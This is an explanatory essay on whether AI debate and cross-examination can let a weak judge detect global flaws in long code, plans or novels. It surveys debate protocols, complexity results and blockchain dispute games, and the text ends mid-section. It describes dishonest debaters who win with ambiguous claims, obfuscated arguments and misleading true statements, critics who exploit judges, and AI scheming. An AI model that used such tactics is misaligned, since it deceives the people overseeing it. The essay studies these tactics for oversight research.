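# Whether debate and cross-examination can expose global flaws in large artifacts

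## Whole-artifact flaws, debate and factored evaluation

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides which side won. When the question concerns a novel, a codebase or a long plan, the judge cannot examine all of it and mostly sees the places that the debaters point to. Flaws that belong to the work as a whole can be hard to judge this way, because the judge could look at any one place and find nothing wrong.

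An artifact is a finished piece of work being judged, and a global flaw is a defect in the whole artifact that no single excerpt shows. The shop, the clinic and the novel in the three cases below are invented, with figures chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Three constructed cases

An online shop runs on a codebase of 400 modules. The module that prints invoices rounds half a cent up, so $2.125 becomes $2.13. The module that keeps the accounts, written by another programmer, rounds half a cent to the nearest even cent, a common convention that stops rounding errors from piling up in one direction. It records $2.12. Either rule is fine by itself, but using both leaves the accounts a cent short on some orders. On other orders the two rules agree. Both round $2.135 to $2.14, so a test that used that price would pass.

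A plan for opening a clinic has 500 steps and a budget of $1 million. No step costs more than $5,000, or half a percent of the budget, and a reader who saw any step on its own would approve it. But the average step costs $2,300, so the whole plan costs $1.15 million, which is $150,000 over budget.

In the middle third of a 300,000-word novel, the characters travel, quarrel and make up. Every page reads well, but by the end of that third the characters want the same things, know the same things and face the same trouble as before.

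One way to prove a flaw to a judge who has not read the artifact is to give a witness, which is a set of pointers, or another checkable object, that suffices to show that the flaw exists. A pointer is a reference to one specific place in the artifact that the judge can look up. The word "witness" comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, where a witness may be hard to find but is quick to check.

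In the shop's code, a pointer to each of the two rounding rules comes close to being a witness. A test order for $2.125, with the invoice and the account entry side by side, would be a witness of the other kind. The clinic plan needs far more pointers. Two hundred steps at the maximum price would cost exactly $1 million, so proving the overspend from individual costs alone takes pointers to at least 201 steps. It is unclear whether the novel's flaw has a witness at all. A critic could quote the scenes at either end of the middle third to show that nothing has changed between them, but plenty of good novels bring their characters back to where they started. The judge would also have to know that nothing in the 100,000 words between those scenes makes up for the lack of change, which depends on every page.

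So "global" can describe a contradiction between two parts of an artifact, a wrong total, or a quality spread throughout the work. A method that exposes contradictory rounding rules may be useless for finding what makes a novel slack, so general claims about what debate can do for "global flaws" deserve some suspicion until it is clear which kind they concern.

### Work longer than its overseers can read

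The problem has become practical because AI systems now routinely produce artifacts of this size. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product that a small team at OpenAI built in five months with the company's coding agent, Codex. The product came to about a million lines of code and some 1,500 merged changes. People wrote none of the code by hand, and they could review changes but did not have to. Codex tended to copy patterns already in the code, including poor ones, and the team at first spent every Friday cleaning up. It then adopted several rules, including one to prefer shared utilities over separate home-made helpers, which would have prevented the two ways of rounding in the constructed shop. The team said it did not yet know how the architectural coherence of such a codebase holds up over years. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model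 of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90% of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and the team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

Open-source AI projects outside the large laboratories show signs of the same strain. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that the amount of code submitted by regular contributors to such projects on GitHub rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. This suggests that reviewers paid less attention, though cleaner code could also explain the drop.

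But length alone does not prevent checking. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which computers can verify proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that experts could not understand his outline of the argument, and *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the unreleased prose version runs to 60,000 pages. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, records that volunteers certified the proof as correct within a day. This was possible because a proof is valid if every step is valid, and a program can check the steps one at a time. Novels and plans lack this property, and most code comes without a formal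 proof. The volunteers also settled only whether the proof is correct, not whether it is needlessly long, which is a flaw much more like those of a novel. Alpöge guessed that most of the proof was unnecessary.

Both volume and difficulty can make oversight hard. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gave the example of an AI-written report on public policy or a scientific experiment. An overseer who does not understand the science can hardly judge such a report, however short it is. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect supervision to get harder as the capability gap widens, especially at machine scale and speed, and conclude that overseers will need help from AI systems. Bodkin and colleagues think that volume threatens to overwhelm people long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. In the constructed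 cases the obstacle is volume, since anyone can see that $1.15 million is more than $1 million.

### One round of debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate in this way. In its basic game, two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents learn by playing against copies of themselves. After training, a developer can take the answer without running the debate. The proposal depends on the hope that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

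Irving and colleagues foresaw artifacts too large to show anyone, such as a 100-page summary of the effects of a monetary policy. They proposed letting the agents reveal small parts of the text as they argue, provided the agents cannot lie about what they reveal. Two agents cannot usefully debate how a coin landed, for example, if the judge never sees the coin. A pointer to a passage meets this condition because it lets the judge see the passage itself.

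Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, turned the game into a stricter set of rules. Applied to the constructed shop, and somewhat simplified, a round goes like this:

1. One debater makes a claim, say that the shop charges and records the same amount for every order, and backs it with a few smaller claims.
2. The opponent objects that two modules round half a cent differently. The claimant can concede the objection or challenge it, and a challenge stakes the debate on whether the objection is good.
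3. The opponent points to the line that does the rounding in each module. The judge looks up both lines and works out what each does to $2.125.
4. The judge gives a verdict on that narrow dispute, and the verdict decides the whole debate.

The claimant may reply that some other module converts the amounts before they reach the accounts. If so, the two lines never meet and the apparent witness fails. The next round examines that reply, and the claimant needs to be able to point to the module. Barnes and colleagues allow such rounds to continue down to a fixed depth. At each stage the debaters pursue only one challenged objection, so the judge reads a single path through a very large tree of possible disputes. Irving and colleagues reason that if both sides argue as well as they can, that path is evidence about the whole tree. Their complexity results make this reasoning exact for idealised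 debaters and judges.

"AI safety via debate" also reports a toy experiment in which the artifact was an image of a handwritten digit. The judge, a small neural network, could not see the image. Two programs, one honest and one lying, each claimed a digit and took turns revealing pixels. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Given six pixels chosen by the debaters, it sided with the honest one in 88.9% of games. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won on any wrong guess, the honest debater won only 74.4% of games. Naming the digit is a simple form of commitment, which means making a detailed claim before knowing which part the opponent will challenge. The result is encouraging evidence that debaters can help a judge by pointing to small parts of an artifact, but a digit is a small and familiar shape, and a few well-chosen pixels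 can rule out most of the alternatives.

They also informally played a second game, in which human debaters argued over photographs of cats and dogs. Each debater could reveal only one pixel per game but could describe as many as they liked. An opponent who knew that a description was false could reveal a pixel to expose it, and not doing so amounted to admitting that the description was true. The threat of using a pointer can therefore have some of the effect of using it. If that carries over to the clinic plan, the judge might accept a debater's list of 201 costs after looking up very few of them.

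### Consultancy and factored evaluation

Whether debate helps depends on what it is compared with. In consultancy, the judge hears one expert, who may be arguing for the wrong answer. A consultant hired to defend the clinic plan could point to fifty real steps that are cheap and sensible, and nobody would mention the other 450. Barnes and colleagues first planned a similar comparison, in which judges would see a single explanation of either the correct or the incorrect answer. They replaced it with a blunter target, which was for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time with at most ten minutes to read the debate. The comparison is still useful because it separates the value of an opponent from the value of hearing from someone who knows the artifact.

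Factored evaluation uses no advocates; separate judges assess small pieces of the artifact, and a rule combines their verdicts. A mechanical version works perfectly for the Riemann proof, because the pieces are steps and the rule is that every step must pass. For the shop, it fails if each judge gets one module, because all 400 will approve. Having judges review every pair of modules would catch the clash, but it would require 79,800 reviews.

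Whether reviewers catch the overspend in the clinic plan depends on the rule for combining their answers. If each reviewer only judges whether one step is affordable, they will all approve the plan, but if each reports a cost and someone adds these up, they will find the overspend immediately. This favours factored evaluation, but the designer must have thought of checking totals beforehand. There is no equally obvious rule for the novel, and averaging page ratings would give it a high score.

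### Two meanings of cross-examination

Cross-examination ordinarily means questioning a person about what they have said or done, and Bodkin and colleagues propose something similar for AI laboratories. In their "comprehension audits", an independent auditor picks a piece of research or code and questions the people responsible for it, much as examiners do in a thesis defence or colleagues do in a design review. The people being questioned may use software to find and display their work but not to produce answers, and they get short notice so that they cannot cram. The audit tests their understanding, so any evidence it gives about the artifact is indirect. If an engineer believes that the shop rounds the same way everywhere, the auditor learns where to look but still has to check whether it does.

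In AI debate, cross-examination means questioning separate copies of a debater, each restored to the moment just after it made a claim and unable to communicate with the others. It addresses a problem found by Barnes and colleagues, whose dishonest debaters avoided refutation by making ambiguous claims and later saying they had meant whatever suited them. For example, a debater who says that the clinic plan is "within budget" might, under pressure, turn out to have left out salaries. In cross-examination, the opponent asks one copy whether the figure includes salaries and another what the salaries come to. If the debater had settled all such details in advance, the opponent can attack the false one. If it had not, the copies are liable to contradict each other, and the opponent can quote the contradiction to the judge. Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues had to approximate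 the method with them, for instance by having them play in teams of two.

### Three positions

The most optimistic view is that debate can expose any global flaw, because a disagreement about the whole always rests on a smaller one, and the debaters can keep narrowing it until the judge has a single point to check. Sceptics reply that some flaws, such as the novel's slack middle, aren't visible in excerpts, so no series of pointers gives the judge good grounds for a verdict. A more modest view is only that debate exposes flaws that factored evaluation misses, because debaters who know the whole artifact can choose which parts to compare.

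Much of the disagreement is about which flaws can be shown with two pointers and which need hundreds, and whether sampling can replace a long list when the dispute is about a total or an average. Another part is about whether the honest debater can find the flaw in the first place. Barnes and colleagues worried that a dishonest debater could present a very large argument containing an error that the opponent cannot locate. The judge may also see every relevant excerpt and still fail to put them together, which experiments with quotations can test. For code and plans, a failing test or a simulation might reveal flaws that excerpts cannot. With the novel, two good readers who have finished all 300,000 words may still disagree about whether the middle third fails to advance the story, which makes it unclear which debater is the honest one.

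## The case that debate can reduce any flaw to one checkable point

The clinic plan illustrates the optimists' argument. The opponent has no single overpriced step to point to, but the debater defending the plan has to claim that it costs at most $1 million, and the opponent can ask for that figure in two parts. Suppose the defender answers that the first 250 steps and the last 250 steps cost $500,000 each. The true total is $1.15 million, so at least one subtotal is too low. The opponent, who knows the plan, picks one that is too low and asks for it in two parts as well. After at most nine rounds a single step remains, for which the defender has had to claim, say, $1,900 when the plan gives $2,300. The judge looks up the step and the defender loses.

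A witness made of individual costs needed at least 201 pointers, but here the judge does nine additions and looks up one cost. The judge has less to check because the judge is now examining the defender's account of what the 500 steps add up to, which contains the error. The steps themselves are still fine. Optimists think this works in general, because a false denial of a global flaw, once spelled out in small claims, must include at least one that is false.

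### Short debates about long computations

Irving and colleagues made the idea precise by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. With one adviser who supplies a witness, it can confirm the "yes" answers to questions in a larger class, NP. Adding an opponent lets it assess claims such as "this plan has a weak point that no contingency measure would cover", where one debater names the weak point and the other tries to name a measure that covers it. Each further exchange lets the judge handle claims with another such layer.

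Their theorem covers debates in which the number of exchanges can also grow polynomially. Debate then decides every question in PSPACE, given a suitable judge and two debaters who play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. That can be very long, since a machine with only 100 bits of memory can pass through 2^100 states before it repeats one. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go, if the game has a limit on the number of moves. A novice who can't tell a good move from a bad one can still check that two perfect players kept to the rules and count the score at the end.

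Halving works for any long deterministic computation. One debater states what the computer's memory contains at the midpoint and at the end. If the stated final contents are wrong, either the first half doesn't lead to the stated midpoint or the second half doesn't lead from there to the stated end. The opponent picks a half that is wrong, the debater states the memory contents at its midpoint, and they repeat the process. For a computation of a billion steps, this narrows the dispute to one step in about 30 rounds.

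Irving and colleagues also imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never seen. A debater who attacks the proof has to name the first mistake, perhaps a lemma on page 1729. This commits the debater to accepting everything before it, so they cannot attack an earlier line if the objection fails. The debate then narrows to one inference, which the judge may be able to check without knowing what all the words mean. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this and left it to experiments to show whether people can do it.

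### States too large to describe

Halving requires the debater to state the midpoint exactly. In the clinic plan, the midpoint is a single sum of money. But if the dispute is about whether the shop's invoices and accounts still agree after a million orders, the midpoint is the whole database after 500,000 orders, which is too much for a judge who has time to read only a few hundred words.

Barnes and colleagues called this the ambiguity problem. A dishonest defender might describe the database at the midpoint as "in order", which fits an enormous number of exact databases. If the opponent attacks the first half, the defender means a database that the first 500,000 orders could have produced, and if the opponent attacks the second half, one from which the remaining orders lead to the claimed result. No database fits both descriptions, but the opponent may be unable to show that in the space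 available.

Their debates about physics, which limited each argument to 250 characters, had the same problem on a much smaller scale. One question concerned an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the tub would overflow only if the combined displacement of ice and air increased, which it doesn't.

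Ambiguity also limits what plain debate can do in theory. If the judge reads the whole transcript, a computer can find who wins under perfect play by searching through the possible debates one at a time, which takes only about as much memory as one transcript. So plain debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE.

Questioning separate copies of a debater lets debate settle harder questions, because it can commit the debater to a description that nobody has written down. The opponent might ask a copy, restored to the start of the debate, what the accounts record for order 411,204. The copy doesn't know which half of the computation the dispute has since moved to, so it cannot tailor its answer. If most copies would answer $2.12, the defender is effectively committed to that figure, as it is to the copies' answers for every other entry in the database. The opponent is a copy of the same model,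 so it can predict these answers and work out which half to attack. By the end, the dispute is about a handful of entries that the judge can read, and the defender cannot change any of them without contradicting the copies.

Barnes and colleagues report that in theory this expands the questions debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class whose "yes" answers have a witness that may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. The copies act like a document too long to write out in full, from which the judge can request any line. But each debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, while it has to stay consistent with its own other copies. Barnes and colleagues suspected that such a game has no equilibrium and that training on it could be unstable.

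### Writing everything out and naming one error

When a computation is short enough to write out in full, the debaters don't need repeated halving. The clinic's defender could write a running total after each of the 500 steps. If the last total is wrong, at least one line does not follow from the line above it and the cost of that step. The opponent names that line, and the judge settles the debate by checking it.

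*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) used this protocol to repair a weakness in the original theory, which allowed the honest debater to do an exponential amount of work. In the new version, the honest debater does only slightly more work than the task requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements the judge needs does not grow with the length of the work. In the paper's example, an AI system drafts a legal contract in which a misplaced comma could cost millions of dollars, and a human rater would see a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

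Debate needs two competing advisers to handle tasks that rely on human judgement. Complexity theorists know ways for a weak checker to test the answers of one powerful adviser, but those methods need an exact mathematical definition of the task. The main theorems behind them fail when some steps depend on human judgement that nobody can write down as code.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also gave a version in which each judgement is a probability, because people don't always agree. In their example, an AI system reviews studies of caffeine and learning. It leaves one study out as flawed and estimates that three quarters of raters would agree. If the opponent objects, raters examine that study, and the system wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. This version saves effort only if small shifts in the individual judgements cannot add up to a large shift in the verdict.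 A verdict on whether most scenes in a novel drag would be too sensitive if the vote across scenes were close. With the figures in the paper's written protocol, settling one disputed judgement also takes millions of samples of human opinion, even when the verdict is no more sensitive than the individual judgements.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how much the judge has to read. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to decide a given yes-or-no question correctly however the dishonest debater plays. They treat the computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each take in two bits and put out one. The debate then has three steps:

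1. One debater writes down the value of every gate.
2. The other debater either accepts the result or names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads the number of the named gate, the value claimed for it and the values of its two inputs, and checks whether they fit.

Identifying one gate takes log₂(size) bits, where size is the number of gates in the circuit. The three values take one bit each, so the judge reads at most log₂(size) + 3 bits. In a circuit with 2^30 gates, one debater writes down about a billion values, but the judge reads only three of them and at most 33 bits in total.

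Their main theorem comes from applying the same trick to the judge's own work. In any debate that a polynomial-time judge can decide, one debater can also write out every step by which the judge would reach a verdict, and the other can name an error in those steps. The judge then has to check only one step, which requires reading O(log n) bits, at most a constant multiple of the logarithm of the input's length, n. Conversely, a judge who reads so few bits can only ever consult a polynomial number of places, so a table of polynomial size can describe everything the judge might do. The questions that debate can decide with O(log n) queries are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint of polynomial length for each input length.

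Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that debate would in practice need around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. They also prove that 20 is the minimum for any question whose answer depends on every bit. For a circuit with a trillion gates, their formula gives 43. Both numbers are tiny, but the paper lists whether debates between real language models scale this way as an open problem.

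### The same game on blockchains

Some blockchains already use dispute games of this kind to protect money. Computing on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, is expensive because many machines repeat every calculation. "Layer 2" chains therefore process transactions elsewhere and post the results to Ethereum, where there must be a way to reject false ones. According to Optimism's *Fault proofs*, the current documentation for widely used layer-2 software, anyone can post a result and anyone can challenge it. The two sides then repeatedly halve the disputed computation until they have narrowed their disagreement to one machine instruction, and a program on Ethereum runs that instruction to determine who is right.

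Base's *Fault Dispute Game* specifies a game of this kind. The players narrow the dispute first to one block of transactions and then to one instruction in the processing of that block. Each side has limited time, as with a chess clock, and a claim stands if nobody counters it in time. Every claim is a hash, a 32-byte fingerprint of the machine's entire state. Nobody can feasibly find two states with the same hash, so a claim commits the player to an exact state that would be far too large to post. This removes the ambiguity problem without the need to question copies, provided the player has the full state stored somewhere.

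Arbitrum, a rival system, has a similar procedure called BoLD. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* describes validators splitting their claims until a single step remains for Ethereum to verify. The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD protocol on mainnet for 'permissionless validation'* reported in February 2025 that BoLD was running on the Arbitrum One and Nova chains. According to Arbitrum's *BoLD*, anyone who knows the correct state and challenges a false claim within a 6.4-day window will always win.

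These games descend from work on how a weak computer can delegate a computation to several servers without trusting any of them. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proved that the weak computer can find the right answer if at least one server is honest. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the length of the computation. They also built a prototype for Windows programs and found it practical on commercial cloud servers. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes TrueBit, an early blockchain version in which a challenger who raises a false alarm pays for the wasted computing. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) builds directly on the two-party procedure of Canetti and colleagues, and *Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the approach to comparing the quality of machine-learning models whose workings the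 judge cannot see.

People trust halving to secure their withdrawals, which counts in its favour, although Optimism also keeps a "Guardian" as a backstop and can pause the whole system. But a dispute game settles only whether the machine carried out its instructions correctly. If the shop's two modules ran on such a chain, a game could confirm that each had followed its own rounding rule. It would never reveal that the two rules clash. To expose the clash, somebody would have to think of running another program to compare the invoices with the accounts.

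### What the proofs take for granted

All of these protocols need an agreed rule for getting from the parts of an artifact to a verdict. In the query-complexity proofs, both debaters and the judge know the circuit beforehand. With the clinic, everyone accepts that costs add up and that the total must stay within the budget. The novel has no such rule. An optimist could suggest listing what each character wants, knows and faces in every scene, and calling the middle third slack if the lists at its start and end match. The debaters could then argue about a single entry. But some good novels would fail this test, so the real dispute would be about the rule, which the proofs take as given.

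Irving and colleagues conceded part of this. They thought that narrowing works perfectly when the judge can combine the considerations by a simple operation such as addition, and were unsure about other cases. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues sets a weaker condition, requiring only that careful people could have verified the result by reading the complete reasoning, however long that took. An optimist can argue that any real flaw meets this condition, because it is unclear what a flaw would consist of if no amount of careful reading could establish it. A sceptic can accept that the novel's flaw meets it and still deny that such reading breaks down into steps that someone who hasn't read the book could check one at a time.

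The judge may also make a mistake when checking the last step. A verdict that rests on three bits will be wrong if the judge misreads one of them. Machine instructions are close to ideal for this check because the same instruction on the same data always gives the same result. Even so, Optimism's system needs two emulators, one on Ethereum and one off it, which Optimism says "must behave identically". Human judges are much less reliable. The protocol with probabilities copes with raters who disagree with each other, but it treats their usual opinion as correct. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open what happens when raters are wrong about some questions.

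Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, found that such errors can multiply when debaters learn from the verdicts. They constructed problems that debaters can learn with at most d mistakes if the judge is perfect. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the debaters make at least some fixed multiple of d × k mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner normally sees the correct labels, it can limit the mistakes caused by k wrong labels to slightly more than k when k is large.

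The proofs also rely on capable debaters. The 2018 and 2026 results assume that debaters have unlimited computing power. The 2023 result requires only a realistic amount of work from the honest debater, but assumes that this debater can predict human judgements very accurately. Lechner and colleagues object that a winning strategy can exist without the debaters being able to find it. In the clinic plan, finding the false subtotal takes only addition. But an honest debater could be sure that a claim about a million lines of code was false and still not know which half to challenge. A dishonest debater can exploit this by making an obfuscated argument. A newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, is meant to solve this problem.

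## The case that some flaws cannot be shown through excerpts

The optimists' protocols all end with a judge who looks at one small piece of the artifact, or of an argument about it, and sees which debater is right. Sceptics doubt that one piece is always enough to settle the dispute. An editor who thinks the middle of a novel is slack may be right but have no passage that would demonstrate this to a judge who hasn't read the book.

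A flaw might be impossible to show through excerpts for several reasons. It may depend on every part of the artifact at once. An expert may recognise it without being able to say how. Quoting a passage may also change its meaning. These reasons support different conclusions about witnesses, though people often treat them as the same.

### Missing, long and undiscovered witnesses

"There is no witness" can mean that nothing in the artifact, even all of it, would establish the flaw, that a witness exists but is too long for the judge to read, or that a short witness exists but nobody can find it. For example, a judge given the prime factors of a very large number can confirm with one multiplication that the number isn't prime, but finding those factors can take longer than anyone has.

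If a flaw had no witness, even a judge with unlimited time could not confirm it. If the witness is long, debate can still help, since the halving protocols are meant to spare the judge a long proof. If the witness is short but undiscovered, the obstacle is the debaters' ability to find it, and pointing to it will work as soon as one of them does.

The claim that no witness exists is hard to defend. If, as optimists argue, careful reading can establish any real flaw, then the full text is a witness, though a useless one for a judge without the time to read it. The sceptic would have to argue either that the flaw is not in the text at all, perhaps because it is a matter of taste, or that seeing every passage would still not be enough to establish it.

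### Properties that depend on every part

In a row of a thousand switches, someone who has looked at 999 still can't tell whether the number switched on is odd, because that depends on the last switch. Any set of excerpts that leaves out even one switch is consistent with either answer.

The novel may be similar. Suppose a critic quotes ten scenes from the middle third, and in each of them the characters end up where they began. The same ten scenes could appear in a good novel, among ninety others in which a marriage slowly fails, or in a slack one, among ninety more like them. The judge has read only the ten and can't tell which novel this is. They aren't a fair sample either, because the critic picked them for being dull. The argument assumes that any set of excerpts short enough to read could come from either a sound whole or a flawed one. Simple arithmetic shows this for the switches,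 but for novels it is only plausible.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises a related worry about large bodies of AI-written research. One of its co-authors is Geoffrey Irving, who also co-wrote the original debate proposal. The worry is about overall estimates of how likely a new AI system is to be scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The paper's example is a set of ten papers that each give some evidence that the system is not scheming. Even if every paper is right about its own uncertainty, the overall estimate can be badly wrong if all ten share an assumption that nobody has noticed.

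Counting repeated evidence as independent can cause a large error, as some invented figures show. Suppose an assessor starts at even odds of scheming, and each paper, taken alone, halves those odds. Ten independent papers would make the odds 1,024 to 1 against scheming. If the ten papers in effect repeat one piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1 against. A reader of any single paper would see nothing wrong.

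Comparing the papers in pairs may not help either, because, as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out, groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them do. For example, if a lamp is on exactly when two fair coins land the same way up, you can't learn anything about the lamp from either coin alone, but the two together determine whether it is on. An assessor could ask an AI agent to select a few key papers, but would then have to trust the selection. A judge who relies on pointers has much the same problem, except that in a debate the opponent also selects some.

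For some properties, no short set of excerpts can be a witness, although the whole artifact still is one. The ten papers are a less clear case, because a compact witness exists even before anyone finds it. It consists of a pointer to the shared assumption in each paper.

### Judgements that experts cannot spell out

The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that people know many things they cannot tell. For example, we recognise a familiar face at a glance, though almost any description of it would fit millions of other people. The British police had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could build a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among others. Medical students can read about symptoms in a textbook, but they learn to diagnose at the bedside. In Polanyi's account, experts rely on many small clues while attending to the whole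 they form, so they often can't list the clues. An editor may likewise sense that a chapter drags without being able to list the signs.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano raise a similar worry about AI debate. They think experts can justifiably be 90% confident about far more questions than they could settle with a written argument of reasonable length that a layperson could check at every step. Experts use concepts that compress a great deal of information, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience. On this view, debate suits knowledge from step-by-step reasoning better than knowledge from seeing many examples.

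Barnes and Christiano's physics debates show how spelling out an argument can make it harder to judge. Two honest arguments each contained about 30 claims when less than half written out. By then, the largest disagreement over any one final claim was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

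The argument from tacit expertise requires that the expert is right and that the judge can't see what the expert sees. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of recognising a bus in a photograph. Most people couldn't say exactly how they do it, but this isn't a problem because the judge can see the bus too. When only the expert can see the flaw, the judge has trouble telling an expert from an impostor. LSE's *Tacit Knowledge*, an introduction to Polanyi's ideas, warns that connoisseurship easily shades into delusion and charlatanry. If two debaters disagree about whether a chapter drags and neither can explain their impression, the judge has nothing to check.

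The benefit of debate seems to come from the judge checking claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of AI debaters and weaker AI judges on code and logic tasks, and debate beat consultancy in three of them. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's speeches as claims to verify, but not when the judge treated them as testimony to summarise. When an expert gives a verdict without reasons, the judge has nothing to verify and can only treat it as testimony.

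None of this shows that a witness doesn't exist. LSE distinguishes a weak reading of Polanyi's word "unspecifiable", that people can follow rules they haven't spelled out, from a strong reading, that nobody could ever spell them out. An experiment Polanyi describes, by the psychologist Lazarus and a colleague, fits the weak reading. They briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. People came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which these were, they named the wrong ones. The list of shock syllables was a short witness, but they couldn't produce it.

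The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that if people know how to do something, there must be an answer to the question of how one does it, and that a machine that reproduced their performance would have the answer in its program. LSE objects that the machine might work quite differently from the person. Even if Fodor is right, the answer could be very long. A modern AI model that predicts which stories readers will like fully specifies one way to do so, but it consists of billions of numbers, which no judge could use.

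Data can partly settle how much of their shared taste people can put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts and records of people's choices, such as which papers won prizes and which stories readers voted for. They trained some models to predict these choices from scores on criteria stated in words, and others to predict them from the texts themselves. In code, maths, law and journalism, the stated criteria captured at least 85% of the preference that the models trained on the texts could predict. In fiction, humour and peer review, they captured 61% to 85%.

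The results behind these averages varied widely between tasks. For stories that ordinary readers voted on, stated criteria captured only 57%. Using 144 criteria instead of 8 improved the predictions, but Spangher and colleagues estimate that further criteria would have added almost nothing. For stories on best-of lists chosen by experts, there was no gap, which counts against the view that expert taste is especially hard to articulate. However, the stories were short, and Spangher and colleagues do not claim that whatever the criteria miss is tacit knowledge.

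Stating a criterion in words also doesn't identify the passages that would show whether a text meets it. Whether small tensions keep the pages turning was one of the best predictors of votes for a story, but the AI judge that scored this had the full text. An editor can easily say that a novel lacks tension from page to page, but the judge would have to read the novel to check. Tacit expertise gives us good reason to expect that honest debaters will often fail to find a witness, but little reason to think that none exists.

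### Quotations out of context

A debater who has found the right passage may still be unable to show a judge what is wrong with it, because a passage gets some of its meaning from the surrounding text. Polanyi held that focusing entirely on one detail destroys its meaning, as when someone repeats the word "table" twenty times, listening to the sound, and ends up hearing only a noise.

Suppose that near the end of the constructed novel's middle third, the heroine tells her husband that nothing has changed between them. A critic accurately quotes the line to argue that this part of the book is slack. But anyone who has read the preceding chapters knows she is lying, because she has stopped wearing a bracelet, left a letter unanswered and started taking the long way home. Each detail is trivial by itself, so to correct the misleading impression that one line gives the judge, the defender might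 need to quote sixty pages, covering all of these details and enough of the earlier chapters to show why the bracelet mattered.

Barnes and Christiano encountered a version of this problem. Dishonest debaters could make claims that were all correct but had a misleading implication. The honest debater had to choose one claim to attack, but none was wrong. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to each round about which answer is better given everything both sides have claimed, so that the honest debater could attack the implication directly.

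Omissions can also mislead a judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites experiments by Michael and colleagues with human consultants, in which many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent can supply the missing evidence if it fits within the length limit. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that, with AI debaters trained on maths problems, limits of up to 150 words stopped critics from exploiting the judge. It also notes that such limits can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

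The argument from context holds only if the relevant context is large and scattered. In code it often isn't, because programmers have to declare most dependencies explicitly, and a defender can point to them. A novel, by contrast, has no list of the earlier pages a given line depends on.

If the surroundings are scattered, a witness has to include them and will be long. A sceptic can go further and argue that if slackness is something a reader experiences while going through the book in order, then perhaps only reading it in order can reveal it, and no collection of excerpts would be a witness. A judge who received all 300,000 words as separate passages in random order would have seen everything without having read the novel. Polanyi thought that taking a whole apart can deepen our understanding of it, but only if we then put it back together. Quotations can help someone who goes on to reread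 the book, which the judge in a debate has no time to do.

### When the opponent can demand commitments

Optimists can answer much of this by pointing out that debaters may demand commitments as well as show excerpts. Even though the answer depends on every switch, halving works here as it did for the clinic's costs, by having the opponent ask whether each half of the row has an odd or even number of switches on.

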